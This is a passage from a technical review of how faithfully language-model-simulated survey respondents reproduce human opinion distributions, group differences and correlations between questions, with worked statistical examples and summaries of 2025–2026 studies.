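In a study of stereotypes, five open models and 193 people rated 50 groups defined by combinations of characteristics such as race and gender. The models were rating these groups, not simulating their members. On average, the models' ratings differed from the human ratings by 1.5 to 2 times as much as people's ratings of different traits differed from one another. Comparing groups by disability, race, nationality, language or socio-economic status gave a ratio below four fifths for all five models. The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively.

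A simulation can be equally inaccurate for every group, so a metric that only compares groups can miss the error. *Synthia* (2025), which builds personas from social media data, uses a "Parity Gap", the largest Wasserstein distance for any group minus the smallest. In the two-party example, the distance is 0.80 in both parties, so the gap is 0.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) proposes a measure that does detect the problem. It divides the differences between simulated groups by the differences between the real groups. With Wasserstein distances, the two simulated parties are 2.4 points apart and the real parties are 0.8 points apart, so the ratio is 3.

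Even a ratio of 1 can be misleading when there are more than two groups, because the differences may be between the wrong ones. If city and country people disagree about a law while men and women do not, a simulator could reverse this pattern and still get the total amount of disagreement right. *Population Fidelity* therefore also checks whether the pairs of groups that are far apart in the survey are far apart in the simulation.

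### Opinions that fit together too neatly

The second loss occurs between questions. Suppose half the public supports stricter gun laws and half supports higher fuel taxes:

| | Supports both | Guns only | Fuel tax only | Supports neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Simulated | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The simulation matches the public exactly on each question, with support at 50%. But the correlation between the two answers is 0.2 among people and 1 in the simulation. A campaign looking for people who support one policy and oppose the other would find 40% of the public and none of the simulated respondents.

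For a longer questionnaire, the participation ratio condenses all the correlations into an effective number of dimensions. With K questions and rᵢⱼ for the correlation between questions i and j:

participation ratio = K² / Σ rᵢⱼ²

The sum includes each question's correlation of 1 with itself. The ratio is K when no two questions are correlated, and 1 when every pair is perfectly correlated. In the example, the ratio is 1.92 (4/2.08) for people and 1 (4/4) for the simulation.

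Across the 15 European questions, Suchecki and Florès found a participation ratio of 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. By the formula, the typical correlation between two questions was about 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini kept more of the human variance than GPT-5-mini but had slightly fewer dimensions, so a pooled measure of spread would reverse their ranking.

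The models received each question in a separate prompt, so their earlier answers could not have influenced later ones. The consistency probably comes from the persona. Personal values accounted for 53% of the explained variation in Gemini's answers and 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 37% in people's. If a model bases its answers to many questions on the same few values, those answers will be correlated.

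Political scientists call this tendency of opinions to be linked "constraint". Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected, and that mainly the politically engaged have tight belief systems. Building on this claim, Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested whether the opinions of simulated publics are also loosely connected. They used three American surveys and personas with age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

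The results below come from a survey with 14 questions about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is a ratio to the human value. The last column shows how closely one human sample matched another across the three surveys:

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
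| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| SD within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three, is the least human-like in every row. Some of this may come from the method, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions in one reply while the other two answered them separately.

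Bang and colleagues then adjusted the simulated answers so that the distribution for each question matched that of a separate human sample. After this correction, pooled measures such as JSD and Wasserstein distance would show almost no difference from the human data. But the correlations between subjects were still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. Also matching the distributions within each party lowered these figures only to 1.21 and 2.03.

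Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same excess in a much wider range of models, comparing 28 of them with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One measure was the share of variance captured by the first principal component, the weighted combination of answers along which respondents differ most, which in political surveys often resembles a left-right scale. This share was substantially higher for the simulated respondents than for people.

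When Barrie and Cerina removed the part of the answers that the persona facts could account for, constraint fell far more in the models than among people. Much of the simulated consistency therefore came from demographics. The models also gave too much weight to the main dimension and missed weaker patterns found among people. Such a simulation could include far too few people who are left-wing on taxes but traditional on family life, even if the share of left-wing answers to each question were right.

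### The best scores and the wrong correlations

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested whether good scores on individual questions go with a realistic pattern of correlations. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models and treated each conversation as one respondent, without a persona. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across conversations. The self-correlation distance compares the two sets:

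distance = √Σ (human rᵢⱼ − simulated rᵢⱼ)²

A distance of 0 means that every pair of questions has the same correlation in both. (The published values must be on a reduced scale. They include an overall strength of about 1.66 for human correlations, and the 143 correlations of 1 between each question and itself would already give √143, or about 12. They are still comparable with one another.)

A Mistral model that reasoned step by step before answering, with some randomness in its output, had the best scores on individual questions when compared with Americans. On scales rescaled to 0–1, the mean squared difference between its average answers and the human averages was 0.022, about the same as between some pairs of Western countries. Its KL divergence of 0.26 was also the lowest of any setup.

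Mistral's self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between the countries in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For example, the pattern of opinions in China was closer to Iran's than Mistral's was to the American one. Mistral's correlations were too strong overall, at 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people.

Matching the overall strength of human correlations is not enough. With the same method, Llama 3 came close, at 1.70, but its self-correlation distance was still 1.29 because it linked the wrong questions. Across all setups, languages and countries, a smaller error in the averages tended to go with a larger self-correlation distance, although the relationship was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.39).

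Libovický's method probably overstates the gap somewhat. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so it could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. Sampling error also adds to the distance, even when the true correlations are the same, and it is larger for the models. With 100 conversations, the minimum he recommends, a correlation is typically off by up to about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for the 2,596 Americans in the survey.

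Random answers can bring a simulation's correlations closer to the human ones without making the simulation more realistic. Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.4 in a simulation and 0.2 among people. If the simulator replaces half the variance in each answer with random noise, the correlation falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the human figure. The simulated opinions have become less stable without becoming more independent of each other.

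### Noise in small groups

Dividing a sample into groups leaves fewer people in each, so some apparent gaps are only noise. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which compares groups defined by two characteristics at once, such as Asian Hindus, requires at least 30 survey respondents per group. If answers within a group have a standard deviation of 1.2, the mean of 30 people differs from the group's true mean by about 0.17 points on average, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 people. A simulator that was exactly right about both groups would seem nearly six times as inaccurate for the smaller one. Minorities usually have the smallest samples, so comparing fidelity between groups can make a simulator look unfair to them when it isn't.

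Small samples also inflate eta-squared, because group averages differ by chance even when the groups do not. With k groups, n respondents and no real differences, its expected value is about:

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

With seven political categories and 100 respondents, this inflation is 6/99, or about 0.06. Chen and colleagues used about 100 simulated respondents per question but the full survey for people, so the inflation mainly affects the simulated results. Their median excess on the American survey ranged from 0.026 to 0.104, depending on the model and prompt, and chance could account for a good part of that. Their bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same respondents, do not remove the inflation.

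The gap between the highest and lowest group is even more sensitive to chance. Suppose a sample has 14 simulated respondents from each of seven categories, and every respondent has a 20% chance of choosing a particular answer. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Chen and colleagues count a split as spurious when the simulated gap is at least 25 points and the human gap is at most 10, so some of these splits may be noise instead of stereotypes. But noise cannot explain their largest results, such as the rise from 1.5% to 67% for confidence in banks.

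When the human sample is the small one, chance instead raises the human eta-squared, which makes the simulation's excess look smaller than it is. Human group differences are then a poor standard for judging a simulator, so *Plausible but Not Valid*, with 263 people, gives them the smallest weight in its overall score.

The strongest evidence of excess comes from studies that allow for these problems. Suchecki and Florès used 14,000 people and an equal number of simulated respondents, and tested each prediction on respondents they had not used to fit it, so that chance differences would not count as explained variance. The persona still explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Bang and colleagues compared one human sample with another and found that the variance explained by party differed by at most 20%. In their simulations, party explained 2.5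 to 7.6 times as much variance as it did among people.

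## How large a difference counts: sampling noise, human baselines and simulator settings

Noise affects comparisons between whole samples too. Simulator C's Wasserstein distance from the divided public H is 0.15 of the scale's length, and two random groups of 14 people from H would be about that far apart on average. A distance of 0.15 means little until the researcher knows how far apart two human samples of that size would be and how well a much simpler method would have done.

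### Two samples from the same public

Take two random samples of n people from the same public. At each cut-off on the scale, the gap between their cumulative distributions averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2F(1 − F)/n). The Wasserstein distance ignores the signs of these gaps, so they cannot cancel out. The typical size of a gap is about 0.8 of its standard deviation, which gives these averages for H:

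| People in each sample | W₁ / scale length | JSD (bits) | Entropy of each sample (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.03 | 1.77 |
| 500 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 1.82 |
| Whole public | 0 | 0 | 1.83 |

With 20 people in each sample, the average estimated JSD is about four times Simulator C's true JSD of 0.02. But small samples underestimate entropy because they miss rare answers. The shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats for K options and n respondents. Comparing 20 people with 1,000 simulated respondents therefore makes the people look less varied than they are, which hides some of the flattening. The flattening is exaggerated if the sample sizes are swapped.

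The upward bias in the distance is largest for good simulators, so small samples make good and bad simulators look more alike. With 50 people and 50 simulated respondents, a perfect simulator would average 0.08 instead of its true distance of 0, and Simulator C would average about 0.16 instead of 0.15.

### Testing whether a gap exceeds chance

Researchers often put an uncertainty interval around a distance by bootstrapping. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) warns that this does not remove the bias caused by sampling noise, because the resampled answers reproduce the chance differences in the original ones. It recommends a permutation test, in which the researcher pools the human and simulated answers, then repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. The results show how large a distance to expect by chance if both sets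 of answers came from the same distribution.

In Hung's simulations, the test found a difference where none existed about 5% of the time, as intended, but it often missed small differences. When the two groups differed only in how polarised they were, it detected the smallest of three differences 8% of the time and the largest 78% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a simulator has preserved two camps.

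Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) argue in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* that any threshold for a "large" distance is arbitrary, so they use a permutation test. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA and told it to answer as a member of a particular group, such as people from the Northeast. For every group, the model's answers differed significantly from the human ones on at least 75% of the questions. As the human answers to a question became more varied, the share of groups the model got wrong rose from about 35% to nearly all.

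A significant difference need not be a large one. Hong and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about:

1.36 × √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂)]

Simulator C's KS distance is 0.15. The threshold for a significant difference is 0.19 with 100 people and 100 simulated respondents, and 0.14 with 200 of each. If the samples matched the true distributions exactly, the same simulator would pass the smaller test and fail the larger one. A p-value is therefore useful only alongside the distance itself and the distance expected by chance. The threshold formula also assumes continuous answers, so it is somewhat too lenient on a short scale.

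### Split halves of the human data

The simplest human baseline comes from splitting the real respondents into two random halves many times and measuring the distance between the halves. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this 2,000 times with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief that people get what they deserve (a "just world"), and the other compared gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

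He then simulated the same people with 252 configurations, each a different combination of settings. They covered nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of dividing the questions between prompts. The distances below are Wasserstein distances divided by the scale length, with the middle 95% of results in brackets:

| Questionnaire | Between human halves | Between people and simulations |
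|---|---|---|
| Just world | 0.05 (0.02–0.09) | 0.19 (0.04–0.36) |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 (0.01–0.05) | 0.07 (0.03–0.12) |

On the first questionnaire, the average configuration was nearly four times as far from the people as the human halves were from each other. On the second, it was just over twice as far. The best configurations were about as close to the people as the human halves were to each other, so their remaining gap is no larger than chance differences between samples would produce. With so few people, though, this is an easy standard to meet.

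It is even slightly too easy. The noise in a distance is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes, so comparing two halves of about 42 people gives a noisier distance than comparing 85 people with 85 simulated respondents. Hung raises this mismatch in sample size as a general problem with split halves. Correcting for it lowers the chance distances from 0.05 and 0.03 to about 0.035 and 0.02.

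Split halves can also show whether a low correlation is the model's fault. For Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, GPT-4.1 simulated 1,271 people from a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area and answered 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its predictions before that survey began, so the model could not have seen the results. They then ranked the questions in several ways and correlated the rankings:

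| Questions ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Ranking the questions by variance gave almost the same order in both halves of the human sample, so sampling noise cannot explain the model's poor ranking. The model's average variance was also too low, at 0.06 compared with 0.10 for humans on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could have used the model to predict which questions would get high answers, but not which would divide people.

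The failure on ideology is harder to judge because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that even the two halves of the human sample produced different rankings. A perfect prediction would exceed the correlation between halves, which Bafna and colleagues treat as an upper limit, because that correlation contains noise from both halves and the prediction would have no noise of its own. If the halves correlate at r, a perfect prediction would correlate with the full sample at about √[2r/(1 + r)], which is 0.72 for ideology. The model's correlation of 0.08 is a clearer failure by that standard.

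### Retests of the same people

A retest asks the same people the same questions again. Since the sample stays the same, any difference comes from changed minds, passing moods and careless answers. This makes a retest a natural reference for digital twins. A twin that matches it predicts a person's answers about as well as that person's own earlier answers do. In Twin-2K-500, for example, participants had a retest accuracy of roughly 82% on their repeated questions.

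Rerunning a model shows only how consistent its answers are. *Plausible but Not Valid*, the study of Lithuanian employees, ran the same 30 personas 20 times on each of 31 models. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the differences between respondents stay the same from run to run. The median was 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people, and 23 of the models were at least as consistent as people. But a simulator that gave each persona its own wrong answers and repeated them in every run would score 1.

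### Uniform guesses and average answers

A uniform distribution represents a guess based only on the number of options. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) uses it alongside a human reference, the average distance between the full human sample and 100 random resamples of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance was about 0.2 for the uniform guess and 0.1 for the human resamples. A distance of 0.15 would be halfway between these two references, but on Cummins's just-world questionnaire it would be three times the distance between two halves of the human sample.

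A simulator that beats the uniform distribution has some information about which answers are popular, although how hard the uniform distribution is to beat depends on how evenly people's answers are spread. A simulator with such information can still lose to it, as even Simulator C narrowly does on Wasserstein distance.

The item-mean baseline is a reference for individual predictions. A simulator that beats it on accuracy has some information about how people differ. The published simulations that Ahn and colleagues tested did not beat it.

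### Statistical models fitted to other people

A harder test is whether a simulator does better than a statistical model fitted to other people's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* used a Gaussian copula, which records how common each answer is and how strongly each pair of items is correlated. The copula then generates correlated random numbers and converts them into answers with the recorded frequencies, without any information about what the questions mean.

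The audit used 68 items on attitudes to workplace change, engagement at work and job performance. It compared 37 language models, each answering for 100 of the 263 employees from a profile of 11 facts. The copula's data came from the other 163 employees. The overall score combines five measures of similarity to the full human sample, and a perfect match scores 1:

| | Overall | Distribution | Correlations | Reliability | Indirect effect | Group differences |
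|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax-M3, the best model | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The real answers score below 1 because 100 people do not perfectly represent all 263. These answers also have a small advantage over the others because they are part of the reference sample. Answers from 53 people held out of the reference sample scored only 0.83.

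MiniMax-M3 and the copula have nearly the same overall score, even though the copula matches the response distributions much better. MiniMax-M3 makes up most of the difference on the indirect effect, which estimates how far positive attitudes to change go with better performance through greater engagement. It scores higher on this component than even the real answers of the people it simulated, probably partly by luck, since it is the best of 37 models. Without this component, the overall scores would be 0.93 for the real answers, 0.85 for the copula and 0.77 for MiniMax-M3.

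A simulator that clearly beat the copula would offer something a modest pilot survey could not. A simulator that does worse than the copula can still be useful, because the copula needs human answers to the same items and the language models received none. In Baltimore, where the questions were new, GPT-4.1 ranked them by mean answer far better than two simple statistical methods based on the previous year's survey (0.71 versus 0.22 and 0.19).

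The audit also found that the models used less of each scale. They chose the end points about 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 points more often. A simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 across items, compared with 1.19 for a real respondent's. A simple classifier could tell simulated respondents from real ones almost perfectly for every model, but it could not do so for respondents generated by a copula fitted to the full sample.

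The models also produced relationships that the human data did not support. The researchers tested seven chains of the form "A affects B, which affects C" for which the human data showed no significant indirect effect. Four of the seven were significant in the models' pooled answers, but the pooled sample is much larger than the human sample of 263, so even a small effect can become significant. Testing each model separately, on about 100 respondents, avoids this problem. The median model had two significant effects out of seven, and GPT-5.4-mini had six. A researcher who used these answers to look for causes of good performance could easily pursue a link that does not exist.

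### Settings that change the measured spread

A simulation's settings can determine whether it passes any of these tests. Among Cummins's 252 configurations, the ones that best matched the distribution on one questionnaire were not reliably better on the other. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations.

With so many configurations, one will usually look good by chance. Cummins split the 85 people in two and chose the configuration that best reproduced the correlation in one half. Its error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. He repeated the exercise with election survey data from 500 people, comparing the pattern of associations between answers. The chosen configuration's correlation with the human pattern was 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second, so it generalized much better. Researchers should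 therefore choose settings with one group of people and report the result for another, and both groups need to be large.

The temperature setting affects the spread of simulated answers by changing the probability of each one. At temperature T, a probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, the other rises from 1% to only 4.5% at 1.5 and to 9% at 2. This helps explain why raising the temperature often restores little variety. Lowering it to 0 removes almost all randomness, and some of Cummins's configurations without demographic details then gave the same answers for the whole sample. Some current models don't let researchers set the temperature, and in the audit Claude Opus 4.7 and the GPT-5 family ran at their default settings.

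Averaging several answers for each persona reduces spread. If the variance is b between personas and w between repeated answers from the same persona, the average of m answers has a variance of:

b + w/m

With b = 0.3 and w = 0.9, the variance is 1.2 for single answers but 0.345 for averages of 20, so the SD falls by almost half. Averaging across models can have a similar effect. When the audit averaged all its models' answers for each persona, the overall score fell to 0.56, lower than any single model's score.

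The number of simulated respondents mainly affects how clearly a difference shows. The audit compared the best language model with the copula on a version of the score that covered only distribution, correlations and reliability. With 10 respondents, both scored 0.69. With 200, the copula scored 0.82 and the language model 0.74.

Asking for percentages instead of single answers removes sampling noise. On a five-option item, 100 answers drawn from exactly the right distribution would still differ from it by an average JSD of about 0.007, while correctly stated percentages would have a JSD of 0. Reduced noise may therefore explain part of any improvement from asking for percentages, but it would explain only a small part of the fall from 0.082 to 0.017 that Chen and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet.

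### Why more simulated answers do not remove bias

Generating more simulated answers reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. For a mean, with k independent simulated answers:

expected squared error = (simulator's true mean − human mean)² + simulated variance / k

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with a yes-or-no question to which 40% of people and 60% of simulated respondents would say yes:

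| Simulated answers | Typical error | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

Going from 10 answers to 1,000 barely improves the estimate, but the interval shrinks until it excludes the true value of 0.40. With distributions, too, more answers from Simulator A would give a more precise estimate of its false neutral majority. Repeated runs can show which kind of error dominates. Giarimpampa and colleagues found that random variation between their runs could not explain the gap between the models and the security practitioners.

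Huang and colleagues propose using questions with existing human results to choose how many answers to simulate. They look for the largest number at which intervals computed from the simulated answers, after some widening, still contain the human averages often enough. Adjusted for the widening, this number estimates how many human respondents the model is equivalent to. It applies to a new question only if that question resembles the old ones.

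On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as those of 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated pupils, the equivalent sample was about 20 people or fewer for all eight. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, and a sample of 20 has one of about 22.

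These figures apply only to averages. On the invented item, Simulator A would count as equivalent to an unlimited number of human respondents by this method, because its intervals would usually contain the human mean no matter how many answers it generated.

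## When a better score does not restore human variety

Developers who try to make simulated answers look more like human ones usually judge success by a distribution measure such as the SD ratio, JSD or Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Each measure compares only some features of the two sets of answers, and a simple adjustment can often change those features without adding information about how people differ. A better score is therefore good evidence of restored variety only if no such adjustment could have produced it.

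Simulator A, which merges the two camps of the divided public H into a neutral majority, is a useful test case:

| | SD ratio | Effective answers | JSD | W₁ | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (humans) | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Simulator A | 0.39 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 1.32 | 60% |
| A with half its answers random | 0.61 | 4.4 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 40% |
| A stretched | 0.69 | 2.6 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 60% |
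| Answers drawn from H | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 4% |

The random version replaces half of A's answers with random picks from the five options. The stretched version moves every answer about 2.5 times as far from 3, enough to match the human standard deviation, and then sets any answer beyond the ends of the scale to 1 or 5. Both versions improve the SD ratio, JSD and Wasserstein distance considerably, but neutral is still the most common answer. The last row ignores A and draws each answer at random from H's known distribution. Its score is perfect, but it requires the answers that the simulation was meant to predict.

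### Adding noise

Noise usually comes from a higher temperature. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations*, a 2026 study of word associations, counted how many different first associations each cue word produced. The average was 38.4 for people. At a temperature of 2, it was 33.8 for a Mistral model, 27.5 for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen. As the temperature rose, the models' associations generally became less typical of human ones, so some of the extra variety came from words that people seldom give.

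*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) argues that variation between runs of one model is noise around a single judgment, while variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. Raising the temperature may also add too little variation, as in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), where Phi-3, a small Microsoft model answering from personas, still varied less than people did.

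Noise also weakens any link between a digital twin and its person. In the random version of A, the SD ratio would rise, but the correlation across people would fall to about a third of its original value, because half the answers no longer depend on the persona and the total spread is larger.

The spread of a model's repeated answers can help predict human answers even if it does not resemble human disagreement. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, query a model several times and give all its answers to a second, smaller model trained to predict human ones. They tested this on artificial data in which the correct answer depended partly on the question's ambiguity. The squared error was 0.33 with one simulated answer, 0.15 with the average of eight, and about 0.08 with information about the spread of the eight.

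On Twin-2K-500, the method cut the error for individuals by 24% compared with the uncorrected model. Some of that gain may come from learning the average answer to each question, since the item-mean baseline also beat the uncorrected model.

### Stretching answers to the human spread

Stretching a model's scores over a wider range cannot change the order in which they rank items. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested several ways to recalibrate the scores that language models give as judges. The median rank correlation with human judgments was 0.494 both before and after recalibration. The scores moved closer to the human scale, but the models were no better at telling good items from bad ones.

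For predictions about individuals, stretching can do harm. Suppose a simulator has the right mean, its answers have a standard deviation of s, and they correlate with people's answers at r. If the human standard deviation is σ, then:

expected squared error = σ² + s² − 2rσs

The error is smallest when s = rσ, so a simulator whose answers correlate weakly with individuals' answers scores best with a narrow spread. If its spread matches the human spread, s = σ, the error is 2σ²(1 − r). The item-mean baseline has an error of σ², so a twin with human-like spread beats it only if r is above 0.5. Peng and colleagues' twins had an average correlation of about 0.2. At r = 0.2, the error is 0.96σ² with the best spread and 1.6σ² with the human spread.

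*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that AI marks clustered too closely around a typical mark. Matching the human spread required stretching them by factors of 1.4 to 2.1. Compared with only correcting the average, stretching raised quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, by 0.032. But it increased the average error by 0.87 marks, because it enlarged the model's mistakes along with the real differences between assignments.

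### Drawing answers from the human distribution

Random draws from the human distribution pass every test that pools the answers to one question. In the example of two parties rating a law, giving every respondent a random answer from the pooled distribution reproduces the total spread and both peaks exactly. The Wasserstein distance within each party is 0.40, half that of the simulator that made each party nearly unanimous. But the random answers don't depend on party, so eta-squared is 0, compared with 0.10 among people.

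This makes random drawing a useful baseline. For the number of items shoppers buy, *Beyond Averages* found that no model beat a baseline that matched the pooled human distribution.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) used a similar baseline to test whether simulations reproduce whole respondents. It measured how well 100 simulated respondents covered the combinations of answers given by 100 real ones. Every language model did worse than the baseline, which drew each answer separately from the human distribution and so ignored all links between questions.

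The study then adjusted the models' answers so that the distribution for each question was exactly right. Coverage became better than with random drawing, so the models had some information about which answers go together. But it was still worse than the coverage from another human sample or from two statistical models fitted to human data.

### Turning written answers into ratings

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, blame poor distributions on the request for a number. Their method, semantic-similarity rating, has a simulated consumer write a short reply about whether they would buy a product. A second model converts the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The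 share given to rating k is proportional to:

similarity to statement k − lowest similarity to any statement

If the similarities are 0.70, 0.72, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.78, subtracting 0.70 from each and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives shares of 0, 0.08, 0.23, 0.38 and 0.31. Maier and colleagues repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

They tested the method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 people in total. Besides KS similarity (1 minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance), they reported correlation attainment. This is the correlation between simulated and human product averages, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human sample:

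| Model and method | Persona | KS similarity | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct rating | Yes | 0.26 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, rates its own text | Yes | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | Yes | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct rating | Yes | 0.39 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates its own text | Yes | 0.59 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity | Yes | 0.80 | 91% |
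| Gemini 2.0 Flash, semantic similarity | No | 0.91 | 16% |

When asked directly, the models mostly answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. Semantic-similarity rating largely corrected this and also ranked the products well. A conventional machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys did worse on the other half, with 0.80 similarity and 65% attainment.

The highest similarity in the study, 0.92, came from GPT-4o without personas, but its correlation attainment was only 50%. In the last row of the table, Gemini's ratings nearly match the human distribution but contain almost no information about which products people prefer. The human averages were all close to 4, so a simulator could score well by producing nearly the same distribution for every product. A company choosing between products would be better off with Gemini's direct ratings, despite their similarity of 0.39.

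Some of the improvement with personas may also come from the conversion itself. In the worked example, a single sentence produces a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.92, so if 1,000 simulated consumers all wrote that sentence, their ratings would still appear to vary. The rows for Gemini with personas are consistent with this explanation, because semantic-similarity rating raised the similarity from 0.59 to 0.80 without improving the ranking of the products.

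The added spread could still be realistic. Of two people who both say they would "probably" buy something, one might tick 4 and the other 5. A direct test would compare the ratings of real people who wrote similar sentences.

In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested a version of semantic-similarity rating that converts each text into one number. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 replies, each meant to express a particular rating. When the same model rated the texts, its errors had a variance of 0.21 and it recovered the intended rating 73% of the time. This version of semantic-similarity rating had an error variance of 0.87 and recovered the intended rating 50% of the time.

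Vera Pichardo points out that its errors were nearly balanced between too high and too low, so they largely cancel in an average. They don't cancel in a variance. If the intended ratings had a variance of 0.50, independent errors of this size would raise it to 1.37. Those errors would look like diversity in a comparison of standard deviations.

*Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) compared 461 American soft-drink buyers with digital twins based on GPT-4o. Semantic-similarity rating gave more varied answers than direct rating, but they still varied less than people's and were too positive about the brands. This version of the method assigned each text to the closest point on the scale, so a single text could not produce a spread of ratings. The brands and the seven-point scale also differed from those in the first study, so the way texts were converted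 to ratings may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

### Asking the model to describe the distribution

Another remedy is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. This greatly improved Claude Sonnet's JSD in Chen and colleagues' study. Meister and colleagues (2025), cited by Bang and colleagues, also found that models describe distributions better than they simulate them.

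A list of percentages contains no individual respondents. A researcher who needs them has to draw their answers from the percentages, and drawing separately for each question removes any link between a respondent's answers to different questions.

In the example about gun laws and fuel taxes, a model could estimate support for each policy exactly. Drawing each simulated respondent's two answers independently would then put 50% of them in favour of exactly one policy, compared with 40% of real people and none of the earlier simulated respondents. That is closer to the real figure, but it removes the link between the two opinions entirely, when the earlier simulation had only made it too strong.

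Asking for percentages within each group keeps some of the links, but only if the model describes the groups correctly. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model exaggerated the differences between groups.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model the distribution of human answers. Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models so that the probability of each answer option matched the share of people in each country who chose it. Suh and colleagues (2025) did something similar for subgroups of the population, using a dataset called SubPOP. This training penalises a model for giving too little probability to a minority answer, so it addresses flattening more directly than a new prompt does.

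Ahn and colleagues examined another kind of fine-tuning, in which the model learns from individual people's answers. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and then used it to predict their answers in the Megastudy. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ahn and colleagues found:

| Megastudy twins | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Median SD ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 |
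| Average error in item means | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| Correlation of item means with human ones | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Recovery of question-specific differences between people | 4.31 | 1.71 |

The last row is in percentage points of the variance in people's departures from the item means. Fine-tuning almost solved the problem as measured by the SD ratio, but every other row got worse.

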